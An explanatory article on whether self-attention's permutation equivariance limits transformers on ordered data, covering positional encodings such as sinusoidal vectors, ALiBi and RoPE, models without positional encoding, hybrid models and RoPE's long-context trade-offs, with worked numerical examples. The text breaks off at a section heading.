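# Does the permutation invariance of transformers limit them on sequences where order matters?

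## How attention treats order, and what is in dispute

The transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences, and nearly all of today's large language models use it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Until then, the leading networks for language were recurrent. They processed a sentence one step at a time and updated a stored state as they went, so order was part of the computation. The transformer's core operation, self-attention, instead compares every element of the input with every other element at once, which suits parallel hardware far better. But self-attention on its own treats the input as an unordered set, so another part of the model has to supply the order.

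Some researchers infer from this property, usually called permutation invariance, that transformers are poorly suited to data in which order carries the meaning, such as sentences, price histories or the steps of a calculation. Others reply that transformers used in practice do receive the order, through one mechanism or another. Which side is right depends on what self-attention computes and what the parts added to it change.

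### Self-attention step by step

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and in a time series it may be a single measurement. The model turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The same token gets the same embedding wherever it appears in the input.

The attention layer then computes three more vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. Each is the token's embedding multiplied by a matrix of learned weights. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as the information needed at a position, the key as the information available there, and the value as the content that goes into the result.

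To produce the output for token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A high score means a good match. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to keep them in a moderate range. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive weights adding up to 1. The output for token i is the average of all the values under these weights. With one token per row, and the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

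Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel and then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately. The original model, by Vaswani and colleagues, used eight heads per layer, with six layers to process the source sentence and six more to generate the translation.

A two-token example shows how attention treats order. The tokens' embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1, and each number serves as its own query, key and value. Token 1 has a score of 1 × 0 = 0 with token 0 and a score of 1 × 1 = 1 with itself. Softmax turns these scores into the weights 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 and e/(1 + e) = 0.731, so token 1 outputs 0.269 × 0 + 0.731 × 1 = 0.731. Token 0 has a score of zero with both tokens, so it weights them equally and outputs 0.5. If the tokens swap places, the products are the same and the sums contain the same terms, so each token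 keeps its output and only the order of the outputs changes.

### Equivariance and invariance

Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of X. A function f is permutation invariant if reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged: f(PX) = f(X). It is permutation equivariant if reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way: f(PX) = P f(X). Self-attention was equivariant in the two-token example, and a short proof shows that it always is.

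Write Q = XA, K = XB and V = XC, where A, B and C are the three learned matrices. Replacing X by PX replaces Q, K and V by PQ, PK and PV. The scores then become

(PQ)(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ

which are the same numbers as before with rows and columns both reordered. Softmax works along each row, and the weight it gives to an entry does not depend on where in the row the entry stands. So if W is the original matrix of weights, the new one is PWPᵀ. Multiplying by the new values gives

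PWPᵀPV = PWV

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Hence Attn(PX) = P Attn(X).

The other parts of a layer process each token separately, so they are also equivariant. A sequence of equivariant steps is itself equivariant, so the property holds for any number of layers. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) prove this for transformer encoders in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, and remark that researchers widely recognise the property but don't clearly understand it.

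The usual wording rather supports them, but it is strictly false. *Self-Attention* (2018), a paper on classifying the sentiment of texts, calls the attention mechanism "completely invariant to sequence ordering". In the example, the list of outputs changed from (0.5, 0.731) to (0.731, 0.5), whereas an invariant function would have returned the same list twice. A summary that ignores position is invariant. The average of the two outputs, for example, is 0.616 in both cases.

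Many models, however, give a single answer for a whole text, and "permutation invariant" is the right term for them if nothing is added to convey order. Such a model may read its answer from the average of the outputs, or from the output at a special end marker that stays in place while the other tokens move. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, use an end marker. They note that, with nothing added to convey order, such a transformer accepts a string only if it accepts every reordering of it. It would have to give the same answer for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

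The looseness is still somewhat misleading, because it suggests that attention destroys an ordering that was present in its input. Without positional information, the input has no ordering, since the vector for "dog" is identical in both sentences. Once the vectors contain their positions, an equivariant layer processes that information like any other content, so a model can depend on word order even if its attention layers are perfectly equivariant. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this by adding the positional vectors first, shuffling the results, running them through the encoder, and undoing the shuffle before the final, task-specific part of the model. They prove that training then arrives at exactly the same weights as it would without the shuffle.

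### How models supply the order

Since their model had neither recurrence nor convolution (a filter that slides along the sequence), Vaswani and colleagues wrote that "we must inject some information" about position. Their own method was to add to each embedding a vector that depends on where the token stands. The entries of this vector come in pairs. For position p, the pair number t holds

sin(p / 10000^(2t/d)) and cos(p / 10000^(2t/d))

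with d now the length of the embedding. Each pair behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round about once every six tokens and the slowest takes nearly 63,000, so their joint reading fixes the position. Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines because a step of k places is then the same linear operation from any starting point, which they hoped would make it easy for the model to learn to attend at a fixed offset. They also tried a table of trainable vectors, one for each position, and found nearly identical results. Early models of the BERT and GPT families used such tables. A table has an obvious drawback, which is that it ends at the longest position in training and has no entry for anything beyond.

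Another approach changes the attention scores instead of the embeddings. T5, a language model from Google, adds to each score a learned number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, with all far distances sharing one number. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) replaces the learned numbers with a fixed rule called attention with linear biases (ALiBi), which subtracts the distance times a slope m from each score. In a model with eight heads, m is 1/2 in the first head and halves with each head down to 1/256. A token ten places back therefore loses 5 points of score in the first head, which multiplies its weight relative to the current token by less than 0.01. In the last head it loses about 0.04 points, which barely changes its relative weight.

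ALiBi's penalty depends only on the distance between two tokens, so it does not distinguish which came first. If tokens could attend in both directions, reversing a sentence would only reverse the order of the outputs. Press and colleagues use ALiBi in models where tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the problem does not arise.

Rotary encoding, or RoPE, also acts on the scores, but by turning the queries and keys. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, started from a requirement: the score between two tokens should depend on their content and on the difference of their positions, and on nothing else. Their solution is easiest to see in the plane. Let R be the matrix that rotates a vector by a fixed angle, so that Rⁱ rotates it i times. RoPE replaces the query qᵢ by Rⁱqᵢ and the key kⱼ by Rʲkⱼ. The transpose of a rotation is the same rotation backwards, so the score becomes

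(Rⁱqᵢ)ᵀ(Rʲkⱼ) = qᵢᵀ R⁻ⁱ Rʲ kⱼ = qᵢᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ kⱼ

and only the difference j − i, or equally i − j, is left of the two positions. Moving a whole passage a hundred places along changes none of the scores within it. The sign of the difference survives too. Take a rotation of 1 radian per token, the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1). The score works out as sin(i − j), which is 0.84 when the key stands one place before the query and −0.84 when it stands one place after.

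Real queries and keys have many more than two entries, so RoPE splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian. It does not rotate the values. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out that rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The rotation takes little computation compared with the attention itself. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) names RoPE as the most common strategy with standard multi-head attention, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data.

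The last source of order is the causal mask, which was designed for another purpose. A language model that writes text learns by predicting every next token of a passage at the same time. If the prediction for a position could draw on the token that comes after it, the model would copy the answer and learn nothing. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero, so each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask also breaks the proof of equivariance. It is a fixed matrix M, with minus infinity above the diagonal and zero elsewhere, which the layer adds to the scores S. Reordering the tokens turns S into PSPᵀ but leaves M unchanged. The proof would require PMPᵀ to equal M, which is true only when P leaves every token in place.

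The table below gives the output for each of the earlier tokens, 0 and 1, in both orders, first for plain attention and then with different signals of order. Rotary encoding is left out because it needs at least two dimensions.

| Signal of order | Order 0, 1: output of token 0 | Order 0, 1: output of token 1 | Order 1, 0: output of token 0 | Order 1, 0: output of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
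| 0.5 added to whichever token stands second | 0.750 | 1.357 | 0.781 | 0.811 |
| Causal mask | 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Causal mask and a penalty of 1/2 per step | 0 | 0.818 | 0.378 | 1 |

In the third row, the embeddings are unchanged and there is no positional encoding of any kind. The outputs still differ between the two orders because the first token can attend only to itself.

### What a transformer can compute in principle

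A model whose output changes with the order may still be unable to make good use of the order. The main result on this question is a theorem that Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved in 2019. It concerns continuous functions that take a sequence of n vectors to another sequence of n vectors, where n is fixed and the inputs stay within a bounded region. Transformers without positional encodings can approximate every such function that is permutation equivariant, and adding positional encodings lets them approximate all the others too. This means that for any tolerance, however small, some choice of depth and weights brings the average error below it. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey of such results, calls a family of models with this property a universal approximator.

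Permutation equivariance is the only property that prevents a transformer without positional encodings from approximating any continuous function of a sequence, and positional encodings remove that restriction completely. *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling* (2023) similarly states that the unmodified transformer cannot approximate general relationships between sequences, because every function it can express has a symmetry that most such relationships lack. If each word is paired with its position, "dog bites man" becomes the set {(dog, 1), (bites, 2), (man, 3)}. The sentence can be recovered from these pairs in any order, so an operation on sets has all the information it needs.

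The theorem fixes the sequence length in advance, so it doesn't guarantee that a model with good weights for 500 tokens will work on 5,000. Yun and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them, but they don't show that training on data would find them. The theorem also doesn't keep the network to a practical size, because the attention layers have a fixed width and greater accuracy therefore requires more layers. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to a later proof that a model can in principle recover absolute positions from the causal mask. That proof relies on universal approximation, which they regard as a practical limitation. Lin and Barcelo likewise distinguish what a transformer can express from what it can be trained to do.

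### The disagreement

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC reasoning tests, put the sceptical view bluntly in October 2024, in a statement that Simon Willison (2024) reposted on his blog. He said that transformers are "a set-processing architecture" and "100% order-agnostic", and that people are wrong to believe they process sequences. In his account, order enters only at the level of features, through the positional vector added to each token's embedding.

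Chollet does not deny that a transformer can use order, and the statement accurately describes the 2017 encoder. It fits current language models less well. RoPE and ALiBi act inside the attention operation in every layer and add nothing to the embeddings. The causal mask is not a feature of the tokens either. One can still call the attention formula alone order-agnostic, but "architecture" then leaves out components that any language model in use has.

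Ailing Zeng and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2022, arguing that in forecasting, self-attention inevitably loses information about time even when encodings are present. This cannot follow from equivariance alone, because by Yun's theorem, transformers with encodings can approximate any continuous function of a series of fixed length. If forecasting transformers do lose the order of their inputs, the cause must be how they learn or the details of their design, and only experiments can establish that.

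Cirrincione (2026) concludes in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* that a transformer with no positional signal cannot solve any task sensitive to word order. The proof applies the equivariance argument layer by layer and assumes that attention scores depend only on the token embeddings. A causal mask violates that assumption. If the mask counts as a positional signal, the theorem still holds, but it no longer shows that a language model needs positional encodings. Kazuki Irie has argued that deep models with a mask do not need them.

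Lin and Barcelo report that transformers with a mask and no positional encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages, under an idealised kind of attention in which each token attends only to its single best match. These languages include patterns that depend on order, such as "no a comes after a b". This formal result does not carry over directly to the models in use, which have softmax attention, but it refutes the general claim that transformers without positional encodings are insensitive to order.

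People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. One is whether a transformer can represent order, and with positional encodings it can, for inputs of a fixed length. Another is whether training leads the model to use the order it receives. If knowing which words are present predicts the answer almost as well as knowing their arrangement, training does little to make the model depend on the arrangement. Only inspecting trained models can settle this second question. Barbero and colleagues examined Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, and found attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, seemingly regardless of what it is. Training did lead that model to use position, but this doesn't show whether the same is true of a forecasting model trained on electricity demand.

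A model that uses order well at the lengths it was trained on may not do so at greater lengths. Press and colleagues tested this on text from Wikipedia. They trained the same 16-layer model several times on 512-token passages, changing only the method of signalling position, and measured how well each version predicted text in longer passages. With sine and cosine vectors, predictions improved for about 20 tokens beyond the training length, held steady until about 50, and then got worse. With rotary encoding the improvement lasted for about 200 extra tokens, and with T5's learned numbers for about 600. ALiBi models still performed well at more than six times their training length. Self-attention has the same symmetry in all these models, so the symmetry cannot explain the differences between them.

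Transformers can also fail on sequences for reasons unrelated to order. One example is the task of deciding whether the letter a occurs an even number of times in a string. Rearranging the string never changes the answer, so permutation invariance is not an obstacle. Yet Lin and Barcelo explain that no transformer with the idealised best-match attention can perform the task on strings of every length, whatever positional encoding it uses.

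## Language models with no positional encoding

Every language model that writes text from left to right has a causal mask, whether or not it also has a positional encoding. The two-token example showed that the mask alone makes the outputs depend on order. But the model predicts the next token from the output at the last position. Without a positional encoding, that output is the same for any order of the earlier tokens after one masked layer, so the model needs a second layer for its prediction to depend on their order.

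### How two masked layers recover the order

The sequences (0, 3, 6) and (3, 0, 6) differ only in the order of their first two tokens. If each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token, and the values are the numbers themselves, each layer replaces every number with the average of the numbers up to and including it.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 0 | 3 | 6 |
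| After one layer | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After two layers | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Second sequence | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| After one layer | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After two layers | 3 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

After one layer, the last position holds 3 in both cases, so a single-layer model would have to make the same prediction for both. The two cases differ only at position 1, where the token could attend only to itself. The second layer averages over position 1 again, which carries the difference to the last position, where the outputs are 1.5 and 2.5.

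The first token contributes to all three of the first layer's averages, the second token to two of them and the third token to one. Their weights in the final output are therefore 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, whereas a single layer gives each of them 1/3. The weights depend on a token's position even though the model has no positional encoding. A real transformer also adds each layer's input to its output and applies a feed-forward network, but neither step moves information between positions, so the same argument applies.

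### Irie's argument

An autoregressive transformer's mask makes it predict each token from only the earlier ones. In *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, Irie (2025) calls a model fully position-sensitive if, whenever two input sequences differ at position i, the outputs differ at position i and at every later position. Such a model can tell any two orderings apart and doesn't need a positional encoding.

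Irie compares the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, the tokens available at the three positions are {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} for one sequence and {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} for the other, so only the sets at position 1 differ. In the second layer, every position uses the first layer's output at position 1, so the sets differ at every position. A stack of operations on sets can therefore behave as an operation on sequences. The usual argument that transformers need positional encodings because self-attention is permutation invariant leaves out this effect of stacking layers. Irie agrees that a masked model with only one layer does need the encodings.

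The claims are slightly too strong. Irie writes that a one-layer model gives the same output at the last position for any permutation, but this is true only when the last token stays in place, because that token supplies the query. In the earlier two-token table, a single masked layer gave 0.731 at the last position in one order and 0.5 in the other.

A model with two layers is also not fully position-sensitive for every choice of weights, because different sets can have the same average. With the weights worked out above, the inputs (0, 11, 6) and (5, 0, 6) both give 67/18 at the last position. Such an exact match is unlikely when the vectors have hundreds of entries. The argument shows that information about order reaches the last position, but whether a model uses it depends on training.

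### Experiments without encodings

The experiments came before the argument. In *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019), Irie, Zeyer and colleagues trained language models for speech recognition on about 800 million words of text from LibriSpeech, an audiobook-based collection. They trained models of three depths, each with and without the original transformer's sine and cosine position vectors, for the same number of updates. The table gives each model's perplexity on test text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower perplexity is better.

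| Layers | With sine and cosine vectors | No encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| 24 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| 42 | 57.7 | 56.8 |

The models without encodings did better at every depth, though the gap shrank as depth increased. They also had lower perplexity on the training text (58.0 against 61.8 with 12 layers), so less overfitting alone does not explain their advantage.

Irie and colleagues also plotted the attention weights of the 24-layer models. With positional encoding, the first layer attended to groups of two or three neighbouring words. Without it, the first layer attended mainly to the current word, and the next two layers spread their attention over more or less all the words so far. Layers 4 to 9 then concentrated on nearby words, much as in the model with the encoding. One would expect broad averaging in early layers followed by local attention in later ones if the model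 derived position from the mask, as in the worked example.

The sentences in this experiment averaged 21 words, and the models scored each one without context from earlier sentences, so the results don't show how well the models would handle a long document. The only positional encoding tested was sine and cosine vectors. Irie accepts that other encodings, especially relative ones such as RoPE, often improve models that can work without them.

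In the same year, Tsai and colleagues showed that masked self-attention is not permutation invariant. Irie objects that this doesn't settle whether encodings are necessary, since a one-layer masked model isn't invariant either and still needs an encoding. Speech researchers quickly adopted language models without encodings, and ESPnet, a popular open-source speech toolkit, included them in its standard recipe. In 2022 Haviv and colleagues, apparently unaware of the earlier work, again found that language models can work without encodings, and several later papers credited them with the discovery. The 2022 models did slightly worse without encodings, whereas the 2019 models had done better. Irie concludes that the effect of removing encodings on performance depends on the setting.

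### Where the signal from the mask fails

The mask provides no information about position when all the tokens are the same. Every value is then the same vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that vector, regardless of the weights or the number of vectors. The first layer therefore gives the same output at every position, so the second layer also gets identical inputs, and so on at any depth. Such a model cannot distinguish the third "a" in a row from the thirtieth. This doesn't conflict with Irie's definition, which compares two different sequences of the same length, but it means the mask alone doesn't number the tokens.

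A different token at the beginning removes the problem. If the start token has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0, the output of uniform attention at position t is 1/t, and a later layer can work out t from that. The models of Irie and colleagues had a token marking the beginning of the sentence, and their first layer attended to it when the current word was a function word such as "the" or "and".

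The signal also weakens as the text gets longer. The values 1/1000 and 1/1001 differ by only about one part in a thousand, and in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, they round to the same number. In a sequence of n tokens with two layers of uniform attention, exchanging the tokens at positions k and k + 1 changes the last output by the difference between their values divided by k × n. In the three-token example this was 3/(1 × 3) = 1. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, exchanging a 0 and a 3 at the beginning changes the output by 0.003, and exchanging them just before the last token changes it by 0.000003. The change is smallest for the most recent tokens, whose order usually matters most for predicting the next one.

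Trained attention isn't uniform, and a model can learn weights that amplify small differences. The local attention in layers 4 to 9 of the 2019 models shows that this happens for ordinary sentences. There are also formal limits. In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) prove that the restriction to star-free languages, which Lin and Barcelo reported for best-match attention, also applies to softmax attention with fixed numerical precision. Practical results at greater lengths are mixed, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found in 2023 that models without encodings did best on reasoning problems longer than those in training.

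Another possibility is to train a model with an encoding and remove it afterwards, as Gelberg and colleagues did in 2025 to extend the context of pretrained language models. Removing rotary encoding, for example, takes the rotation out of every attention score. A head that used the rotation to find the preceding token will lose that ability unless further training provides another way to find it. The model still has the signal from the mask and whatever it learned to do with that signal in earlier training.

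### How local layers supply a sense of distance

Most large models that now leave out positional encodings do so only in some layers. These are hybrid models, which mix full attention with local or recurrent layers. The most common local layer is sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to the most recent w tokens. The main reason for mixing layers is to save memory, since a full attention layer has to keep a key and a value for every earlier token, while a window layer keeps them only for the last w. The local layers also help with position.

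Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how. (NoPE stands for "no positional encoding", and a global layer is one with full attention.) They begin with a model before training, when attention is nearly uniform and the values of different tokens are unrelated. A window layer then outputs the average of the last w values. With a window of 64, two adjacent tokens have 63 of their 64 terms in common, tokens two places apart have 62, and so on. The cosine similarity of two outputs, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, is therefore about

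1 − d/w

for tokens d places apart, and zero once the windows no longer overlap. This holds anywhere in the text.

A masked layer with full attention averages over all tokens so far, so nearby outputs average nearly the same terms. Near token 1,000, two outputs 10 positions apart share 99% of their terms. Their similarity in this case is the square root of the shared fraction, and the next table compares it with the similarity in a window layer.

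| Distance between the tokens | Window of 128, anywhere | Full attention, near token 1,000 | Full attention, near token 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.609 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.219 | 0.949 | 0.994 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.894 | 0.987 |

Similarity falls with distance in all three columns. In the window layer it falls steeply and at the same rate everywhere, but under full attention it falls more slowly as the text gets longer. Zuo and colleagues had earlier shown that full attention with a mask makes nearby tokens similar, but they used sequences of only about 30 tokens, which are too short for this flattening to matter.

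The next full attention layer can use this similarity as a measure of distance. If its query and key matrices were the same rotation, the score for two tokens would be the dot product of their vectors, which is larger when the vectors are more similar. After a window layer, closer tokens have more similar vectors, so they would score higher. This bias resembles ALiBi's penalty on distance, except that it comes from the contents of the vectors. Random query and key matrices do not produce it on average, so training has to align them.

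Dawes and colleagues tested this account on models with 120 million and 350 million parameters, trained on 12 billion and 24 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. Window layers alternated with full attention layers that had no positional encoding, and the windows ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The similarity pattern was present before training and grew stronger with training and depth. In the full attention layers, scores barely depended on distance at first, but early in training they became higher for recent tokens, as the account predicts.

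Nearby words in real text are related, which might explain their similar vectors without any effect from the window. To test this, Dawes and colleagues repeated the measurements with tokens drawn at random. The vectors again became less similar with distance, though the pattern carried over to the attention scores less consistently than in natural text.

Most of these models used rotary encoding inside their window layers, so only the layers that cover the whole text lacked explicit positions. The variants with no encoding at all are better evidence of what windows can do. They trained successfully with small windows, but their predictions became drastically worse with large ones. This fits the explanation, since a large window gives a flat slope and so a weak signal of distance. In both kinds of model, smaller windows led to better predictions despite using less computation. Dawes and colleagues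 add that comparing window sizes doesn't isolate the effect of the bias towards recent tokens.

Attention windows tell such a model roughly how far back a token lies, but not where the token is in the text. Puvvada and colleagues found in 2025 that simple classifiers could read a token's absolute position from the internal vectors of models with full attention and no positional encodings, but not from those of hybrid models.

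### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows that the approach works at the largest scale. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of about a million tokens, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. Of its 93 layers, 24 use gated MLA, a form of full attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which is recurrent.

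The model card doesn't mention positional encoding, but the released configuration shows that the 24 full attention layers have none. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the designs of recent models, reports this from the configuration, and Dawes and colleagues say the same, citing the Kimi Team's technical report. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka adds that no layer of the model has positional encoding, which he believes is a first for a frontier model.

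Its order comes from the mask and from the KDA layers. Each KDA layer keeps a fixed-size table of associations between keys and values. At each step it shrinks the existing entries by factors that depend on the current token, corrects the value stored under the current key, and writes in the new value. Irie points out that the simplest form of linear attention, the family to which KDA belongs, also updates a table step by step but only adds to it. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, that layer is no more sensitive to order than ordinary masked attention, although it looks recurrent. With a shrinking factor of 0.9, by contrast, writing a and then b leaves 0.9a + b, while writing b and then a leaves 0.9b + a.

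The shrinking also gives the model information about distance. If each step retains a fraction λ of what came before, Dawes and colleagues calculate that the similarity of two outputs d steps apart is about λᵈ, which again doesn't depend on the length of the text. For λ = 0.99, this is 0.90 at a distance of 10 and 0.37 at 100. They also trained small models that alternate KDA with full attention. As with windows, vectors became more similar to their neighbours with depth, and the full attention layers learned to attend more to recent tokens. SGLang, a software project for running such models, likewise attributes Kimi K3's information about position to the KDA recurrence.

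Kimi K3 is good evidence that full attention layers don't need their own positional encoding. But three quarters of its layers process the text in order, so it isn't evidence that a model with only masked attention would work as well.

### What hybrids gain and lose on long texts

Removing positional encoding from full attention layers often helps with long texts. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on passages of about 4,000 tokens. Hybrids without positional encoding in their full attention layers predicted text better than a model with rotary encoding throughout, both within and beyond the training length. So did models with full attention in every layer and rotary encoding in only some.

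When Liu and colleagues mixed attention heads with and without rotary encoding inside each layer, the best ratio in most cases was three with the encoding to one without, so removing it from more heads usually did not help. Hybrids whose local layers used sliding windows did best on texts longer than those in training, but after further training on passages of about 32,000 tokens, hybrids with linear attention did better.

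An average over many tasks can hide losses on some of them. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared three models of 665 million parameters that Qiao and colleagues had trained in the same way. The first had full attention and rotary encoding in every layer. The second kept rotary encoding everywhere but limited attention in half of its layers to windows of 128 tokens. The third was like the second but had no positional encoding in its full attention layers. The tests included RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and other tasks on long texts, and a new task in which the text contains four keys, each with a value, and the model must return the value for one of them. Each key consists of four words, and the task gets harder as the keys share more words. These are the scores, in per cent, at about 16,000 tokens.

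| Task | Rotary encoding, full attention | Rotary encoding, half windows | No encoding in full layers, half windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, average | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| RULER, several queries at once | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| One key of four, no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| One key of four, two words in common | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

The model without a positional encoding in its full attention layers was far better at returning several items but clearly worse at choosing one item among similar ones. It made no consistent gains on RULER's tasks of tracking variables and counting words.

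Enouen and Galhotra trace the difference to how the models retrieve information. They gave each model a list of which object is in which box and asked where one of the objects was. They then replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a second prompt, chosen so that the answer would show whether the model was retrieving by place in the list or by content. At the shorter of two training lengths, retrieval by place accounted for 17.6% of answers in the fully rotary model and 10.0% in the one with no encoding in its full layers. A simple classifier could identify an item's place in the list from internal vectors 94.8% of the time in the fully rotary model and 82.7% of the time in the other. It could identify which object went with a box about 99% of the time in both.

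The same contrast appeared in 22 publicly available models. Every model that uses one rotary scheme throughout relied more on position, relative to content, than any model that varies the scheme between layers. The second group includes Command R7B, which has no positional encoding in its full attention layers, but also Gemma 3, which has rotary encoding in every layer and changes only the rotation speeds. This comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of leaving the encoding out, so the three matched models are better evidence.

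Even there, the missing encoding accounts for only part of the loss. With two words in common, the score fell by 9 points when windowed attention replaced full attention in half of the layers, and by another 18 when the encoding was removed from the rest. After further training at about 32,000 tokens, the windows accounted for the larger share of the loss, at 25 points compared with 11 for removing the encoding. A large part of the weakness thus comes from restricting half of the layers to 128 tokens, which is unrelated to permutation invariance.

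Enouen and Galhotra expect models to track position less accurately as windows become smaller relative to the text, though they have not tested this. Dawes and colleagues found that models predict text better with smaller windows. Both could be right, because predicting ordinary text depends mostly on recent words and seldom requires a model to know that an item was seventh in a list.

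## Rotary encodings in long contexts

Most large language models still use rotary encoding in at least some layers. In those layers, a single attention score reflects both a token's content and its distance. Several papers from 2026 argue that these two kinds of information interfere with each other more as the text gets longer.

### Fast and slow rotations

A constant B, called the base, sets the speeds at which the pairs of query and key entries rotate. With h pairs, pair n turns by

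B^(−n/h) radians per token, for n = 0, 1, …, h − 1

The original design used a base of 10,000. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a head with 128 rotary dimensions (64 pairs) and a base of 500,000, as in Meta's Llama 3. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair turns 5,215 times and the slowest about 0.01 times. The same formula gives the values for the pairs in between. The last column of the table shows how much a pair's contribution to the score can change when a key moves by one token, as a share of the largest contribution that pair can make.

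| Pair | Tokens per turn | Turns in 32,768 tokens | Largest change from one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 5,215 | 96% |
| 17th | 167 | 196 | 3.8% |
| 33rd | 4,443 | 7.4 | 0.14% |
| 49th | 118,000 | 0.28 | 0.005% |
| 64th | 2.6 million | 0.01 | 0.0002% |

The fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring positions, but their contribution rises and falls many times over a long text. The slow pairs contribute almost the same amount at any distance, so they are better suited to matching content wherever it appears.

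Which pairs count as slow depends on the length of the text. In this example, 35 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn within 8,192 tokens, 42 within 32,768 and 49 within 131,072. For longer contexts, developers usually raise the base, which slows every pair except the first. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this. A head's preference for similar tokens over random ones weakens with distance, so each context length requires a minimum base. If the base is too small, a model may still predict text well on average but lose the ability to retrieve information from far back.

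### Reversed preferences and indistinguishable positions

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that a larger base is only a partial remedy. They hold the content of a query and its keys fixed and vary the distance. As the context grows, the probability that a nearby key fails to outscore the same key much farther away approaches 0.5, the same as guessing. The probability that a key outscores another at one distance but loses to it at a different distance also approaches 0.5. The score can also stay the same when a key moves or when a different token replaces it.

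Wu and colleagues concentrate on two failures. In semantic reversal, a change of position alone reverses which of two keys scores higher for a query. For a query about a country, "France" might score higher than "chair" at one distance and lower at another. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the head to distinguish the two positions. Only the second failure resembles the order-blindness that critics of transformers have in mind, since in a reversal the score depends too much on position.

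A simplified head with only two pairs shows how the failures are connected. Suppose the score of "France" minus the score of "chair" at distance m is

D(m) = cos(0.0014m) + b cos(m)

The first term comes from the 33rd pair in the table. The second comes from the fastest pair, and its strength b depends on the content. The first term changes slowly and stays close to 1 over the first few hundred tokens. For that range, the next table shows how much a one-token move changes the score at different values of b, as a fraction of the score's overall size, √(1 + b²).

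| Strength of the fast term (b) | Largest change from one token | Distances with a reversed preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | none |
| 2 | 0.86 | about 33% |
| 10 | 0.95 | about 47% |

A weak fast term keeps the preference stable but makes neighbouring positions look the same, while a strong one distinguishes them but makes the preference unstable. Setting the fast term's strength to 0.5 avoids both problems, but only in short texts. After about 740 tokens, the slow term has fallen to 0.5 and the preference starts to reverse at some distances. Over a full cycle of the slow term, which takes 4,443 tokens, both terms average about zero and the preference is reversed at about half of all distances.

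A larger base would slow the first term and postpone the reversals. In a real head, it would also slow nearly all the other pairs, so they would respond less to a one-token move. Du and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable and that raising the base helps attention distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions.

### The limit on context length

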